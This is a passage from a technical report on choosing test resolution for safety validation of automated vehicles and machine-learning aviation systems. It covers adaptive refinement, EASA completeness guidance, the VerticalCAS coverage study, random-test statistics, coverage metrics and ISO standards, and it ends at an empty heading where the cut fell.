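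If engineers have slope bounds, they can stop testing when every region is either decided or smaller than a minimum size, and list the undecided ones. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that they combine requirements, safety measures, benchmarks and engineering judgment to decide when to stop, and that time and money also influence the decision.

### Returning to regions that looked safe

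Adaptive refinement can fail badly if a region looks safe at first and is never tested again. In the cut-in illustration, test 4 proved a quarter of the parameter space safe. Suppose the vehicle's software does not recognize a car that cuts in at a gap of 60 to 70 m with a closing speed of 5 to 7.5 m/s. The vehicle would not brake and would eventually crash. Test 4, at 55 m and 3.75 m/s, would still pass. The engineers would never test the region again because the slope bounds do not allow for such a fault.

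*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) makes a similar assumption. Its method sets the density of tests by the level of risk and runs none in situations classed as trivial, where the vehicle has to do little or nothing. The method therefore cannot detect dangerous behavior in these situations, such as steering into another lane.

One remedy is a bonus for sparsely tested regions, as in HOO and LAMBDA, but it can take a long time to work. In one five-parameter search, LAMBDA neglected one of the five dangerous regions for the first 35,000 tests before returning to it. DiCriTest, the region-scoring method described earlier, achieves a similar effect to the bonus by picking some of its new regions without regard to danger.

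Engineers can also set aside some of their tests to run at random points across the whole space, including regions they have already declared safe. The fault in the illustration affects 1/36 of the space. With 33 random tests, a tenth of the 330 that fixed widths would need, engineers would have about a 60% chance of finding it. They would need 107 for a 95% chance. These tests should be separate from any held back to check the final resolution, because a result that has guided refinement can't check it independently.

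## How aviation and other fields set test resolution

In aviation, the regulator helps decide how much testing is enough, whereas fixed bins and adaptive refinement leave that decision to engineers.

### What EASA asks for

In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks developers to verify that their test data cover the entire ODD, with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". To assess completeness, it suggests, among other methods, dividing the input space into hypercubes (the same as bin combinations) and counting the data points in each. The number of subdivisions depends on "the granularity required for the associated operating parameter". EASA does not explain how to determine this granularity or how many points each hypercube needs. It expects a case-by-case assessment that uses several methods and considerable expert judgment.

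Stefani and colleagues read this as requiring at least one test in every relevant combination, but EASA's wording may allow less. EASA asks developers to cover all pairs of ODD parameters when they evaluate a trained model's performance, and the whole ODD when they check its stability, which means that small disturbances such as sensor noise do not upset the output.

The concept paper is also non-binding guidance, and the issue that contains this wording dates from March 2024. EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The third issue, open for comment until August 12, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations without a human present (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency was still working to apply its proposed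 rules to individual areas of aviation. No binding rule yet requires complete coverage, although Stefani and colleagues write that EASA's guidelines "mandate" it.

### The collision avoidance study

Stefani and colleagues applied their method to VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They described each encounter with five variables:

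| Variable | Range | Bins | Bin width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 30 ft |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 1 s |
| Previous advisory | Nine values | 9 | – |

The altitude bins are slightly smaller than the height of an Airbus A320. Together, the five variables have 55,296,000 bin combinations.

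Stefani and colleagues first reduced two variables to a single bin each. They ignored the previous advisory because it serves to keep the advice consistent over time, not to describe the aircraft's positions. They fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed because that aircraft flew level in all their scenarios. This left 192,000 combinations.

They then excluded altitude differences too large to close in the remaining time. A near mid-air collision requires a vertical separation below 100 ft, and the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 ft/min, or 53.3 ft/s. With τ seconds left, the largest relevant altitude difference is therefore

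*h*ₘₐₓ(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × τ)

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 ft. From about 26 seconds upward, it covers the whole altitude range.

Finally, they excluded encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the lower one is descending. The last two steps left 76,416 of the 192,000 combinations. The formula implies that the altitude limit removed about a fifth and that excluding diverging encounters then halved the rest.

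| Step | Combinations left | Removed in this step |
|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | – |
| Two variables reduced to one bin each | 192,000 | 99.7% |
| Altitude limit | About 153,000 | 20% |
| Diverging encounters excluded | 76,416 | 50% |

The data came from earlier simulations and contained 1.97 million recorded states. These covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. After the exclusions, they covered 2,001 of 76,416, or 2.62%. Coverage fell because the exclusions removed more than two thirds of the covered combinations, but they also reduced the number of combinations still to test from 185,545 to 74,415.

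The low coverage is unsurprising because the earlier simulations had a different purpose. Each covered combination already contained about 300 states on average, so more simulations of the same kind would probably have added little coverage. The study's software lists every missing combination, and engineers can turn the list into new tests. Testing from this list is much more efficient than random testing. If each test hit one of the 76,416 combinations at random, it would take about 900,000 tests on average to hit them all.

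### Were the bins and exclusions justified?

Stefani and colleagues demonstrated the coverage process but not criticality-based bins, because they assumed that criticality was constant across each variable's range. They suggest that time to closest approach may need finer bins where more time is left, because an early advisory is far more valuable than one issued a fraction of a second before a collision.

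The slope-bound rule gives a rough idea of how better bins might look. If the other aircraft flies level and neither aircraft changes its vertical speed, the vertical separation at closest approach is the size of

*h* − *u*·τ

where *h* is the relative altitude and *u* the aircraft's own vertical speed. Across one bin, altitude changes this result by 30 ft and time by up to 53 ft. Vertical speed changes it by up to 200 ft, because a difference of 200 ft/min can last for a full minute. A test at the center of a combination might therefore need 142 ft to spare to prove the whole combination safe, which is more than the 100 ft that defines a near collision.

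By this rule, vertical speed needs the most bins of the three variables, but it had the fewest. Using about 44 bins for altitude, 94 for vertical speed and 47 for time would keep the number of combinations roughly the same and reduce the required margin to about 103 ft. Vertical speed needs narrow bins only when much time is left, because with 5 seconds to go, a difference of 200 ft/min changes the separation by just 17 ft. This calculation ignores the effect of the advisories, so it is only a starting point for choosing bins.

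The exclusions matter even more than the bin widths, and only the altitude limit is based on physics alone. It excludes altitude gaps that the aircraft could not close in the time left, whatever the system advises, provided that the other aircraft flies level. Stefani and colleagues point out that the closing speed doubles if both can climb or descend. The limit would then cover the whole altitude range when about 13 seconds or more remain.

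Excluding diverging encounters is harder to justify, because it assumes that the system will not give bad advice. In an invented example, an aircraft is 200 ft below another and descending at 500 ft/min, 15 seconds before closest approach. If nothing changes, the vertical separation will grow to 325 ft. But if the system wrongly advises a climb, and the pilot starts climbing at 1,500 ft/min after 5 seconds, the aircraft will end up within 10 ft of the other's altitude. Stefani and colleagues write that their method discards no safety-relevant combination, yet it would discard this encounter.

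Ignoring the previous advisory could also hide faults, because VerticalCAS can give different advice in the same encounter depending on what it last advised. If a fault appears only after an instruction to climb, a combination can count as covered even though none of its tests could have revealed the fault. Keeping all nine values of the previous advisory would give 687,744 combinations, still only about 1% of the original number.

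Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed is legitimate if the ODD includes only traffic in level flight. Otherwise, even 100% coverage would give no evidence about encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends.

Engineers could keep all five variables if they covered only pairs of values, as EASA asks for performance evaluation. The original bins form 19,280 pairs, which take at least 6,000 tests to cover. Each previous advisory would then be tested with each altitude, each vertical speed and each time. However, the dangerous climb in the example depends on altitude, vertical speed and time together, so tests that cover only pairs could miss it. Engineers could use pairs to check the variables they have fixed, and full combinations for the rest.

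### Granularity in ForMuLA

EASA had already worked on completeness with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in the ForMuLA project, which ended with a report in April 2023. According to EASA, the project studied how formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, could help assure machine learning. Its test case was a neural network for ground maintenance that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment.

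Stefani and colleagues describe ForMuLA's completeness check as the closest existing equivalent to theirs. It divides the ODD into subspaces and verifies that each contains enough examples, but the ForMuLA report does not specify how fine the subspaces should be. The demonstration used only two categorical variables, the mission pattern and the operating environment, and the project team judged the result by looking at a plot of the distribution.

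ForMuLA proposes choosing the examples with methods such as Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many intervals as there are tests and uses each interval once. This spreads a small number of tests well, but it does not guarantee a test in every combination of intervals. With two parameters and ten tests, for example, it covers all ten intervals of each parameter but only 10 of the 100 combinations.

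The project's formal methods could help with another weakness of bins, which is that one test provides little evidence about the rest of its bin. A proof can cover every point in a region, so engineers could use wider bins wherever a proof succeeds. However, EASA warns that the tools do not yet scale well to large models. According to its concept paper, current methods also appear to work only for local evaluations.

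### Deriving the operating conditions from data

All of these methods assume that engineers already know the ODD. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from recordings instead. Their method gives each recorded condition *i* a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that condition and falls toward 0 with distance. It then combines the functions:

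α(*x*) = 1 − [1 − α₁(*x*)] × … × [1 − α*ₙ*(*x*)]

For example, if two recorded conditions contribute 0.5 and 0.4 at some point *x*, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The point belongs to the ODD if the result reaches a threshold. Engineers use held-back recordings to set the threshold, based on how many of these the ODD may wrongly exclude. If a condition known to be outside the ODD scores too high, the software repeatedly narrows the function that contributes most until the score is low enough.

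The resulting region can follow curved dependencies between parameters, whereas setting a separate range for each parameter always produces a box. Engineers could therefore leave out combinations in the box's empty corners. Repeated recordings of the same condition count only once, so common conditions do not dominate the region's shape.

A condition may be missing from the ODD only because nobody recorded it. Tests could then reach full coverage without including the rarest and possibly hardest conditions. This gap is acceptable only if the system can detect that it has left its ODD and respond safely. Christensen and colleagues do not use their region to set bin widths, so engineers would still have to decide how finely to divide it.

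### Flight control laws

Aircraft engineers faced a similar problem long before they used neural networks. Flight control laws are the rules software uses to turn a pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. Before flight, in a process called clearance, engineers must show that these laws keep the aircraft stable and controllable throughout its flight envelope, the permitted range of conditions such as speed and altitude.

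Engineers traditionally place a grid over the flight envelope. At each grid point, they check the stability criteria with uncertain quantities, such as the aircraft's mass and center of gravity, at their extreme values. Ten uncertain quantities have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of extremes at every grid point. Engineers choose the grid spacing by judgment, and the worst case may lie between two grid points or between the extremes.

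*Advanced Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (2002), edited by Fielding, Varga and colleagues, presents alternatives developed by a European research group, including an optimization algorithm that searches the continuous ranges for the combination that comes closest to violating a criterion. *Optimization Based Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (2012), edited by Varga, Hansson and Puyou, reports on a later European project that applied this idea to a civil aircraft. Such searches can find worse cases than the grid contains, but they can also miss the true worst case, so finding no violation does not prove safety. The search therefore supplements the grid, which at least guarantees that engineers check every part of the envelope.

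### Autonomous ships

In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, Torben and colleagues (2022) test ships without using a grid. They write each requirement in a formal language that lets software calculate a margin for every simulated run. For example, if a ship must always stay at least 50 m from other vessels, a run in which it comes no closer than 62 m has a margin of 12 m.

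A Gaussian process then predicts the margin for untested conditions. The method chooses new tests where the predicted margin is low or uncertain. It stops when it finds a violation or when the model predicts, with the required confidence, that the ship will meet the requirement everywhere in the parameter space. The required confidence thus sets how closely the tests are spaced. As in the battery study, test results determine where the resolution becomes finer.

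Torben and colleagues tested whether the collision avoidance system of a small, fast vessel kept safe distances, completed its mission and followed the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. Their method verified some of these requirements in a feasible time and found violations that would have been difficult to detect by hand or by brute force.

As with GUARD, the result depends on the margin changing smoothly. This assumption may fail when a ship switches from passing another vessel on one side to passing it on the other. Stopping at the first violation suits a developer who will fix the fault and start again, but it does not show how much of the parameter space is unsafe.

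### What carries over to road vehicles

The list of missing combinations can be used unchanged for road vehicles, because nothing in it is specific to aircraft. Excluding combinations on physical grounds is harder on the road, because a car may follow another for minutes, whereas two aircraft pass each other at a predictable time, after which the danger is over.

In the constructed cut-in example, suppose engineers consider only the first 5 seconds and assume that faulty software could accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s². At an initial closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap could shrink by 5 × 5 + ½ × 3 × 5² = 62.5 m. A collision is therefore possible even in the easiest of the 18 combinations, which has gaps of 60 to 70 m and closing speeds up to 5 m/s. Engineers could not exclude any of the 18 without assuming that the software works.

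Automated cars have a problem much like that of the previous advisory. Their response can also depend on what they were doing a moment before, as the inconsistent braking of the autopilot Apollo showed. In the illustration, engineers could add a parameter for whether the car is already braking when the other car cuts in, which would double the 18 combinations to 36.

Combining a grid with a worst-case search, as in flight control, is also useful for cars, because a grid alone can make a problem look much smaller than it is. In the illustration, testing each of the 18 combinations at its center, with average reaction and braking, produces one collision, in which the car has 4.3 m less room than it needs. A search over all four parameters would lead to the shortest gap, the highest closing speed, the slowest reaction and the weakest braking, where the car has 38 m less room than it needs.

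Bins also describe a car's inputs less completely than those of VerticalCAS, which receives a handful of numbers that the bins describe directly. A car's cameras record far more than any list of scenario parameters can describe, including the other car's color, reflections and the background, so two runs in the same bin may give the software very different images. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that similar inputs can diverge inside a neural network, so covering the operating conditions does not guarantee uniform coverage of what the network has learned. For a car that relies on cameras, engineers would need to repeat tests within a bin with varied appearances, however narrow the bin is.

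## Checking whether the resolution is fine enough

A test at one point in a bin is evidence about the rest of the bin only if the vehicle behaves similarly there. This smoothness assumption can fail in two ways. The outcome may change gradually but still differ too much across the bin, as in the first cut-in illustration, where a passed test at a gap of 15 m did not reveal the collisions at 13 m. Or the outcome may change abruptly, because the software recognizes the other car at one point but not at another nearby. Narrower bins solve the first problem but may not solve the second, because a small region of failures can lie between two closely spaced tests.

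### Evidence against smoothness

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* states that smoothness between test values "does not generally hold". It adds that an earlier survey by Neurohr and colleagues found no method for ensuring smoothness.

Neural networks are a major reason to doubt that test results hold between the tested scenarios. Mori, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks*, examined how engineers turn continuous parameters into separate tests for driving functions that contain such networks. Mori (2024), in *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving*, summarizes the result by saying that testers must justify interpolating between two scenarios, and that such interpolation "may not be applicable" for components based on neural networks. A network learns its task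 from examples, which do not fully specify what it should do with other inputs. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of DNN Limitations in AD* (2026) still lists unreliable performance in rare, novel or adversarial conditions as a limitation of these networks.

The 2022 result concerns components, however, and a perception error does not always change what the vehicle does. The vehicle can tolerate isolated errors, but not persistent ones. In the hypothetical cut-in example, the automated car analyzes ten images per second and the closing speed is 15 m/s. Missing the other car in one image delays braking by 0.1 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 1.5 m. If the software misses the car in 10% of images at random, the chance of missing it in five consecutive images is 1 in 100,000. But if low sun hides the car, the software may miss it in every image.

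Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, studied the effect of bin width on a complete braking system. A simulated car approached a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s from 50 m away and had to stay more than 5 m from it. The car could brake only when it detected the obstacle, and at a distance of *x* meters the probability of detection was

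*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(*x* − 35)))

The probability of detection is 18% at 50 m and 95% at 5 m. The researchers divided the distance into bins, estimated a range of detection probabilities for each bin from data, and used these to calculate a range for the probability that the car would stop safely. When they ignored changes in detection probability within each bin, the calculated range contained the true probability of stopping safely only if the bins were very small. Between 30 and 40 m, for example, the probability of detection falls from 62% to 38%, but an estimate for the whole bin describes only the average.

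Cleaveland and colleagues widened each bin's range by the estimated change within it, which made the final range correct at every bin width they tried. The method also worked in a driving simulator with YOLO11, a neural network that detects objects. However, they estimated the change from a smooth curve, which would not show a sudden drop in detection at a particular distance. They also point out that narrower bins contain fewer data points, which makes the estimate for each bin less certain.

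The braking study shows that feedback between perception and driving does not make wide bins safe, even when detection changes smoothly. Complete driving systems can also behave irregularly, as the autopilots did when they failed tests that were easier than ones they had passed. The objection that Mori and colleagues studied only components therefore justifies testing the whole vehicle, but not assuming that its behavior changes smoothly.

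Some researchers assume that their resolution is fine enough. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) acknowledges that dividing a continuous space into bins can introduce inaccuracies. It avoids the problem by assuming that, in given environmental conditions, perception errors follow the same distribution throughout a bin. Testers can check this assumption by running more tests.

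### Halving and shifting the bins

One check is to split each bin in half in a sample of regions, test the centers of the new bins and count how many verdicts change. A verdict changes if at least one new test passes where the original test failed, or fails where it passed. Another check is to shift the whole grid by half a bin, which puts the new tests at the corners of the old bin combinations, as far as possible from the old tests.

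The table shows the results of both checks for the 18 combinations in the cut-in illustration, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². Three of the combinations contain collisions.

| Tests | Number of tests | Collisions | Combinations in which they reveal collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original centers | 18 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Centers of halved bins | 72 | 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Shifted grid, without the edges of the ranges | 10 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
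| Shifted grid, with the edges | 28 | 3 | 3 of 3 |

Halving the bins changes two verdicts. In one combination that had failed, a new test passes. In another that had passed, with gaps of 20 to 30 m and closing speeds of 10 to 15 m/s, a test now ends in a collision. The third combination has collisions only in one corner, and engineers would have to halve the bins again to find them. Because the danger in this example is greatest at the corners, the shifted grid finds all three with fewer tests, but only if engineers include the edges of the ranges. The shifted grid could miss a failure in the middle of a range that halving would find, so it is worth doing both.

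With ten parameters, halving every bin width takes 1,024 new tests per combination. Halving the bin width of one parameter at a time takes 20 and shows which parameter's bins are too wide, though it can miss failures that require several parameters to change together. Engineers can also reduce the number of tests by checking a random sample of combinations. If none of the verdicts changes in a sample of 60, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all verdicts would change. They should draw some of the sample from regions with low criticality scores, where the bins are widest.

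When a verdict changes, engineers should narrow the bins in that region and neighboring regions, then repeat the check. If verdicts keep changing at the same rate after several rounds, narrowing the bins further is unlikely to help. Engineers then have to correct the software or estimate a failure rate for the region from many random tests.

### Random tests held back from the design

Halved and shifted grids still follow a regular pattern. Random tests do not, and they allow a statistical conclusion if engineers have not used them to choose or refine the bins. Suppose engineers run 3,000 independent random tests and see no failures. If the true share of failures were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

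*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

The usual approximation is −ln(0.05)/3000, or about 3 divided by the number of tests. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes the same rule in ISO 21448, where it determines how far a car must drive without a failure.

The limit applies to the distribution from which engineers draw the tests. If they draw values evenly from each range, it limits the share of the parameter space in which the system fails. It limits the share of real cut-ins in which the system fails only if they draw values as often as those values occur in traffic. Even then, 0.1% may be far too high, because at 4.71 cut-ins per hour it would allow a failure every 212 hours of driving.

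The result also does not rule out a small region in which the vehicle always crashes. In the illustration, suppose a software fault occurs only when each of the four parameters falls within a particular tenth of its range. This region would span 6 m in gap, 1.5 m/s in closing speed, 0.04 seconds in reaction time and 0.6 m/s² in braking. It would fill 0.01% of the parameter space, and 3,000 random tests would have a 74% chance of missing it. Engineers would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of finding it.

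The fixed grid of 147,060 tests might do worse. It has only three bins for reaction time, with centers at about 0.37, 0.50 and 0.63 seconds. If the fault occurred only between 0.40 and 0.44 seconds, no test in the grid would trigger it.

Engineers can learn more about individual regions by spreading the random tests evenly across the 18 combinations. With 3,000 tests, each combination would get about 167. If none failed, the upper limit for a single combination would be 1.8%. For the limits to hold for all 18 at once, engineers can divide the permitted 5% error probability by 18, as Cleaveland and colleagues do with their bins. This raises the limit for each combination to 3.5%.

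Testers should decide on the number of random tests in advance. If a test fails, running more until the failure rate looks acceptable would give an unsafe vehicle several chances to pass. After using a failure to correct the software or the bins, testers need a new set of random tests for the next check.

Extreme value theory can also use the smallest margins in passed tests to estimate how often even smaller margins occur, including the negative margins of failed tests. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, studies of recorded driving used this method to obtain collision estimates consistent with accident statistics, with much less driving than the rule for tests without failures requires. The estimates depended strongly on the choice of safety measure. The method also cannot predict a sudden fault that produces no near misses before the first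 crash.

### Rechecking after a software update

After an update, engineers cannot simply multiply the old criticality scores by a correction factor. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* states that there is no established method for adjusting failure probabilities from an earlier system to a new one, and the same is true of criticality scores.

A quick first step is to rerun a fixed set of old tests and compare the margins. In the illustration, suppose the new version waits an extra second before braking whenever the closing speed is below 8 m/s, to avoid needless braking. At 7.95 m/s, the vehicle loses 7.95 m of its margin, while at 8.41 m/s it loses nothing. These speeds are neighboring test values in the grid with separate regions, and the old slope bound allows their outcomes to differ by at most 1.8 m. The difference is now about 7 m, which disproves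 the bound even if both tests pass. The engineers then have to recalculate the criticality of closing speed and the affected bin widths.

Companies also replay recorded sensor data through new software, which reduces the amount of driving needed. If the sensors change, engineers need new recordings, because a camera's or radar's resolution and mounting position can affect what it detects. A recording also cannot show how other drivers would have responded to the vehicle's new behavior.

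### Finding the cause of a failed check

The location of the changed verdicts can show whether the criticality scores are wrong. If the scores are right, narrower bins already compensate for steeper changes, so changed verdicts should be rare everywhere. Suppose halving the bins changes the verdict in one of 50 finely divided regions but in nine of 50 coarse ones. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance, so the scores for the coarse regions are probably too low.

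If tests fail in the coarse regions, the scores may come from an older software version. Engineers can check this by running the same tests on both versions. If only the new version fails, they should recalculate the scores on that version and divide those regions again. They need to record the software version with every score to make this check possible.

An important effect missing from the simulator is harder to detect, because halved bins, shifted grids and random tests all use the same simulator. The parameter behind that effect gets a low criticality score, and every check seems to confirm the score. Engineers find the error only when they repeat some of the tests with a real vehicle.

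In the illustration, suppose the simulated car brakes at 6 m/s² on a wet road and the real one at 4 m/s². The real car needs 1.0 m more distance than the simulated one at a closing speed of 5 m/s, 4.2 m more at 10 m/s and 9.4 m more at 15 m/s. The difference grows with the square of the speed, whereas an error in reaction time would make it grow in proportion to the speed, so the engineers should suspect the braking model. They need to correct the simulator, recalculate the scores and repeat the affected tests. Tests on a closed track can reproduce rare traffic events, but the surroundings are simpler than on a real road and engineers cannot control the weather.

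Engineers can suspect a missing parameter when tests with the same listed values give different results. Suppose they repeat one cut-in 20 times while varying everything that is not on their list, such as the background and the position of the sun. The car crashes in three of the four runs with low sun and in none of the others. If the sun made no difference, the probability of this pattern would be 0.35%. But engineers who compare 50 such properties are fairly likely to find such a coincidence, so they should check the pattern with new runs that change only the sun's position. If the effect is real, they need to add sun angle as a parameter and score all the parameters again. They would never find this problem with a simulator that always puts the sun in the same position.

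Low-scored regions that nobody has retested may produce no warning. Engineers can find these regions by recording when they last tested each one and with which software version, and then run some of the random tests there. If one of these tests fails, the engineers should correct that region's score and retest every other region that received a low score for the same reason, such as a slope bound that the failure has disproved.

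## What the finished coverage shows and who accepts it

Once halving and shifting the bins no longer changes any verdicts, engineers can report the bins' coverage to whoever approves the vehicle. If bins differ in width, the same tests can produce very different coverage figures.

### Coverage with unequal bins

All the usual coverage figures for bin combinations have the same form:

coverage = (total weight of the tested combinations) / (total weight of all required combinations)

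If every combination has a weight of 1, this is a simple count. Engineers can also weight each combination by its share of the parameter space, how often it occurs, or its criticality.

In the constructed cut-in illustration, suppose engineers divide the gap more finely at higher closing speeds:

| Closing speed | Gap bins | Combinations with a test |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m/s | 2 bins of 30 m | 2 |
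| 5–10 m/s | 3 bins of 20 m | 3 |
| 10–15 m/s | 6 bins of 10 m | 3, all with gaps above 40 m |

The engineers test the center of each of these eight combinations, and the vehicle passes every test. They then merge the six combinations at the highest closing speeds into one, without running new tests. The table below uses the invented traffic shares from the exposure example. Criticality is the probability of a crash multiplied by exposure, as in the scenario library by Feng and colleagues.

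| Weight | Coverage of 11 combinations | Coverage after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 73% | 100% |
| Share of the parameter space | 83% | 100% |
| Share of cut-ins | 98.7% | 100% |
| Criticality | 20% | 100% |

The three untested combinations make up only 1.35% of cut-ins but about 80% of the predicted crashes, so leaving them out barely lowers coverage weighted by probability but sharply lowers coverage weighted by criticality. The criticality-weighted figure depends entirely on the model that predicts the crashes. Only three of the 11 combinations contain predicted crashes, so engineers could reach 100% by testing those three and skipping the other eight.

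If engineers have already based the bin widths on criticality, a simple count gives critical regions more weight because they contain more bins. In the earlier division with local slope bounds, the slowest third of the closing-speed range contained 900 of 63,420 combinations, or 1.4%. Also weighting the combinations by criticality would count criticality twice.

Coverage cannot show that bins are too wide, however they are weighted, because a single test counts for the full weight of its bin. Engineers can detect the problem with the slope-bound rule, under which the eight tests prove only 28% of the parameter space safe, both before and after the merger. They should therefore report the share proved safe alongside the coverage, with the slope bounds used to calculate that share.

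### The SUNRISE metrics

The European SUNRISE project developed a framework for assessing automated vehicles. In a review for the project, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, distinguish six types of metric. Besides coverage, exposure and the criticality of scenarios, these are:

- **Completeness:** whether a scenario's description contains everything needed to run and analyze it.
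- **Diversity:** how much the scenarios differ from each other.
- **Complexity:** how difficult a scenario is for a driver or an automated vehicle.

EASA's "completeness" requirement concerns what SUNRISE calls coverage. None of the six metrics determines a bin width, because criticality here describes a scenario, not a parameter.

The review sorts coverage metrics by whether they are percentages and whether 100% is achievable in practice, two properties that Alexander and colleagues had recommended. Some metrics are not percentages. One measures the uncertainty of an estimated parameter distribution on a scale from zero to infinity, which makes it hard to tell when there is enough data.

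A metric by Glasmacher and colleagues lacks only the second property. Each scenario covers an ellipsoid in the parameter space, and

coverage = (volume covered so far) / (estimated volume that could be covered)

The denominator of the coverage percentage is estimated by fitting a curve to the growth of the covered volume. The curve approaches its limit without reaching it, so 100% coverage would require infinite data.

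Bin coverage has both properties, which makes it a convenient target, but engineers can also reach the target by using coarse bins. A low figure can mislead too. De Gelder and colleagues point out that the missing tests may concern conditions that cannot occur, such as rain inside a tunnel. They conclude that no single metric is sufficient and that researchers still need to validate the metrics and work out how to combine them. They suggest using exposure as a weight in the safety argument. This would carry the weakness of probability weighting into the final judgment unless engineers also report the untested critical regions.

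### What full coverage meant in the Scenario Coverage Index

The coverage index by Chandra Shekar and Arab ignores combinations of parameters, so a score of 100% can establish little. They weighted the five parameters equally, and their 1,024 simulations scored 100% but covered at most 6.8% of the bin combinations. Half of the simulations involved only vehicles, although one of the five parameters is the speed of a pedestrian or cyclist.

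The 1,024 simulations could test the reported 87% of critical combinations only if at most 1,177 combinations were classified as critical. The 87% figure therefore does not measure coverage of the other combinations, at least 92% of the total, where a wrong classification could hide a failure.

Some parameters also have wide bins. The time at which a pedestrian appears varies in one-second steps. At the highest pedestrian speed, 2.5 m/s, that step corresponds to 2.5 m of walking, which is more than the width of most cars. A pedestrian could pass in front of the car in one test and behind it in the next, while an appearance time between those two would lead to a collision.

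The index also does not depend on the test results, so a score of 1.0 shows that each listed value occurred in at least one test, not that the vehicle was safe. The simulated vehicle, driven by the standard autopilot of the CARLA driving simulator, collided in 127 of the 1,024 runs (12.4%). Chandra Shekar and Arab report lower indices for scenarios written by hand (0.68) and from templates (0.82), but this comparison shows only that their method used more of the individual parameter values.

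### Why a covered bin is not a proven bin

A test can also run faulty software without revealing the fault. In 1992, the software researcher Jeffrey Voas described three conditions for a test to reveal a fault:

1. **Execution:** the test runs the faulty part of the program.
2. **Infection:** the fault produces a wrong internal value.
3. **Propagation:** the wrong value changes an output that the testers check.

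The chance that a random test reveals the fault is the probability of execution, times the probability of infection given execution, times the probability of propagation given infection.

In the cut-in illustration, suppose the software recognizes motorcycles one second late. Every test in the bin combination with gaps of 30 to 40 m and closing speeds of 5 to 10 m/s runs the recognition software, but suppose only 5% of them use a motorcycle. Even with a motorcycle, the delay causes a collision at only about 0.03% of the possible parameter values, where the gap is short, the closing speed high, the reaction slow and the braking weak. A random test in this combination therefore has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of ending in a collision.

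A test with a motorcycle at the center of the combination passes with a margin of 19.1 m, but the margin would have been 26.6 m without the fault. Testers who compare the margin with its expected value would notice the difference in every test with a motorcycle, which raises the chance of finding the fault to 1 in 20. For a real vehicle, they may have no formula for the expected margin, but they can record when the software first recognizes the other road user.

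Some of the metrics in the SUNRISE review measure coverage inside the software. Neuron coverage, by Tian and colleagues, is the fraction of a network's neurons that the tests activate. This corresponds to execution, since an active neuron can still contribute to a wrong result. Laurent and colleagues set a stricter condition for the settings that govern a vehicle's decisions. A scenario covers a setting only if changing that setting by a certain amount changes the simulation's result, so the effect has to propagate.

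Voas estimated the probabilities of infection and propagation by altering programs and their internal values. Engineers can similarly insert faults into the vehicle's software, as Birkemeyer and colleagues did with the adaptive cruise control. Real faults may be harder to detect than inserted ones.

### What the standards prescribe

The international standards for road vehicles leave test resolution to the manufacturer. ISO (2025) describes ISO 34505 as a method for evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases, and lists frequency, criticality and complexity as examples of criteria. The standard's clause on coverage gives recommendations, whereas most of its other clauses contain requirements. A method for ranking tests by several criteria appears in an informative annex, so manufacturers do not have to follow it.

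ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), which covers automated driving on motorways and similar roads, has annexes on varying parameters and on dividing the test space into segments. These annexes are the closest the standards come to addressing test resolution, but they are informative, so they give guidance and set no requirements. The standard defines a critical scenario as one with at least one risk factor, a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe. By this definition a scenario is either critical or not, so engineers cannot use it to calculate how narrow a bin should be.

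The scenario analysis in ISO 34502 also deliberately leaves out some weaknesses of the individual system, such as a machine-learning algorithm that misclassifies objects. This allows several manufacturers to use the same analysis. But the omission is a serious limitation for setting bin widths, because such weaknesses can make the outcome change abruptly. The standard refers engineers to ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 for analyzing the system itself.

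Under ISO 21448, manufacturers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and derive validation targets from them. The standard does not prescribe a test resolution or a measure of parameter criticality. ISO 34502 adds detail on choosing concrete scenarios but leaves the bin widths to judgment.

### What regulators ask for

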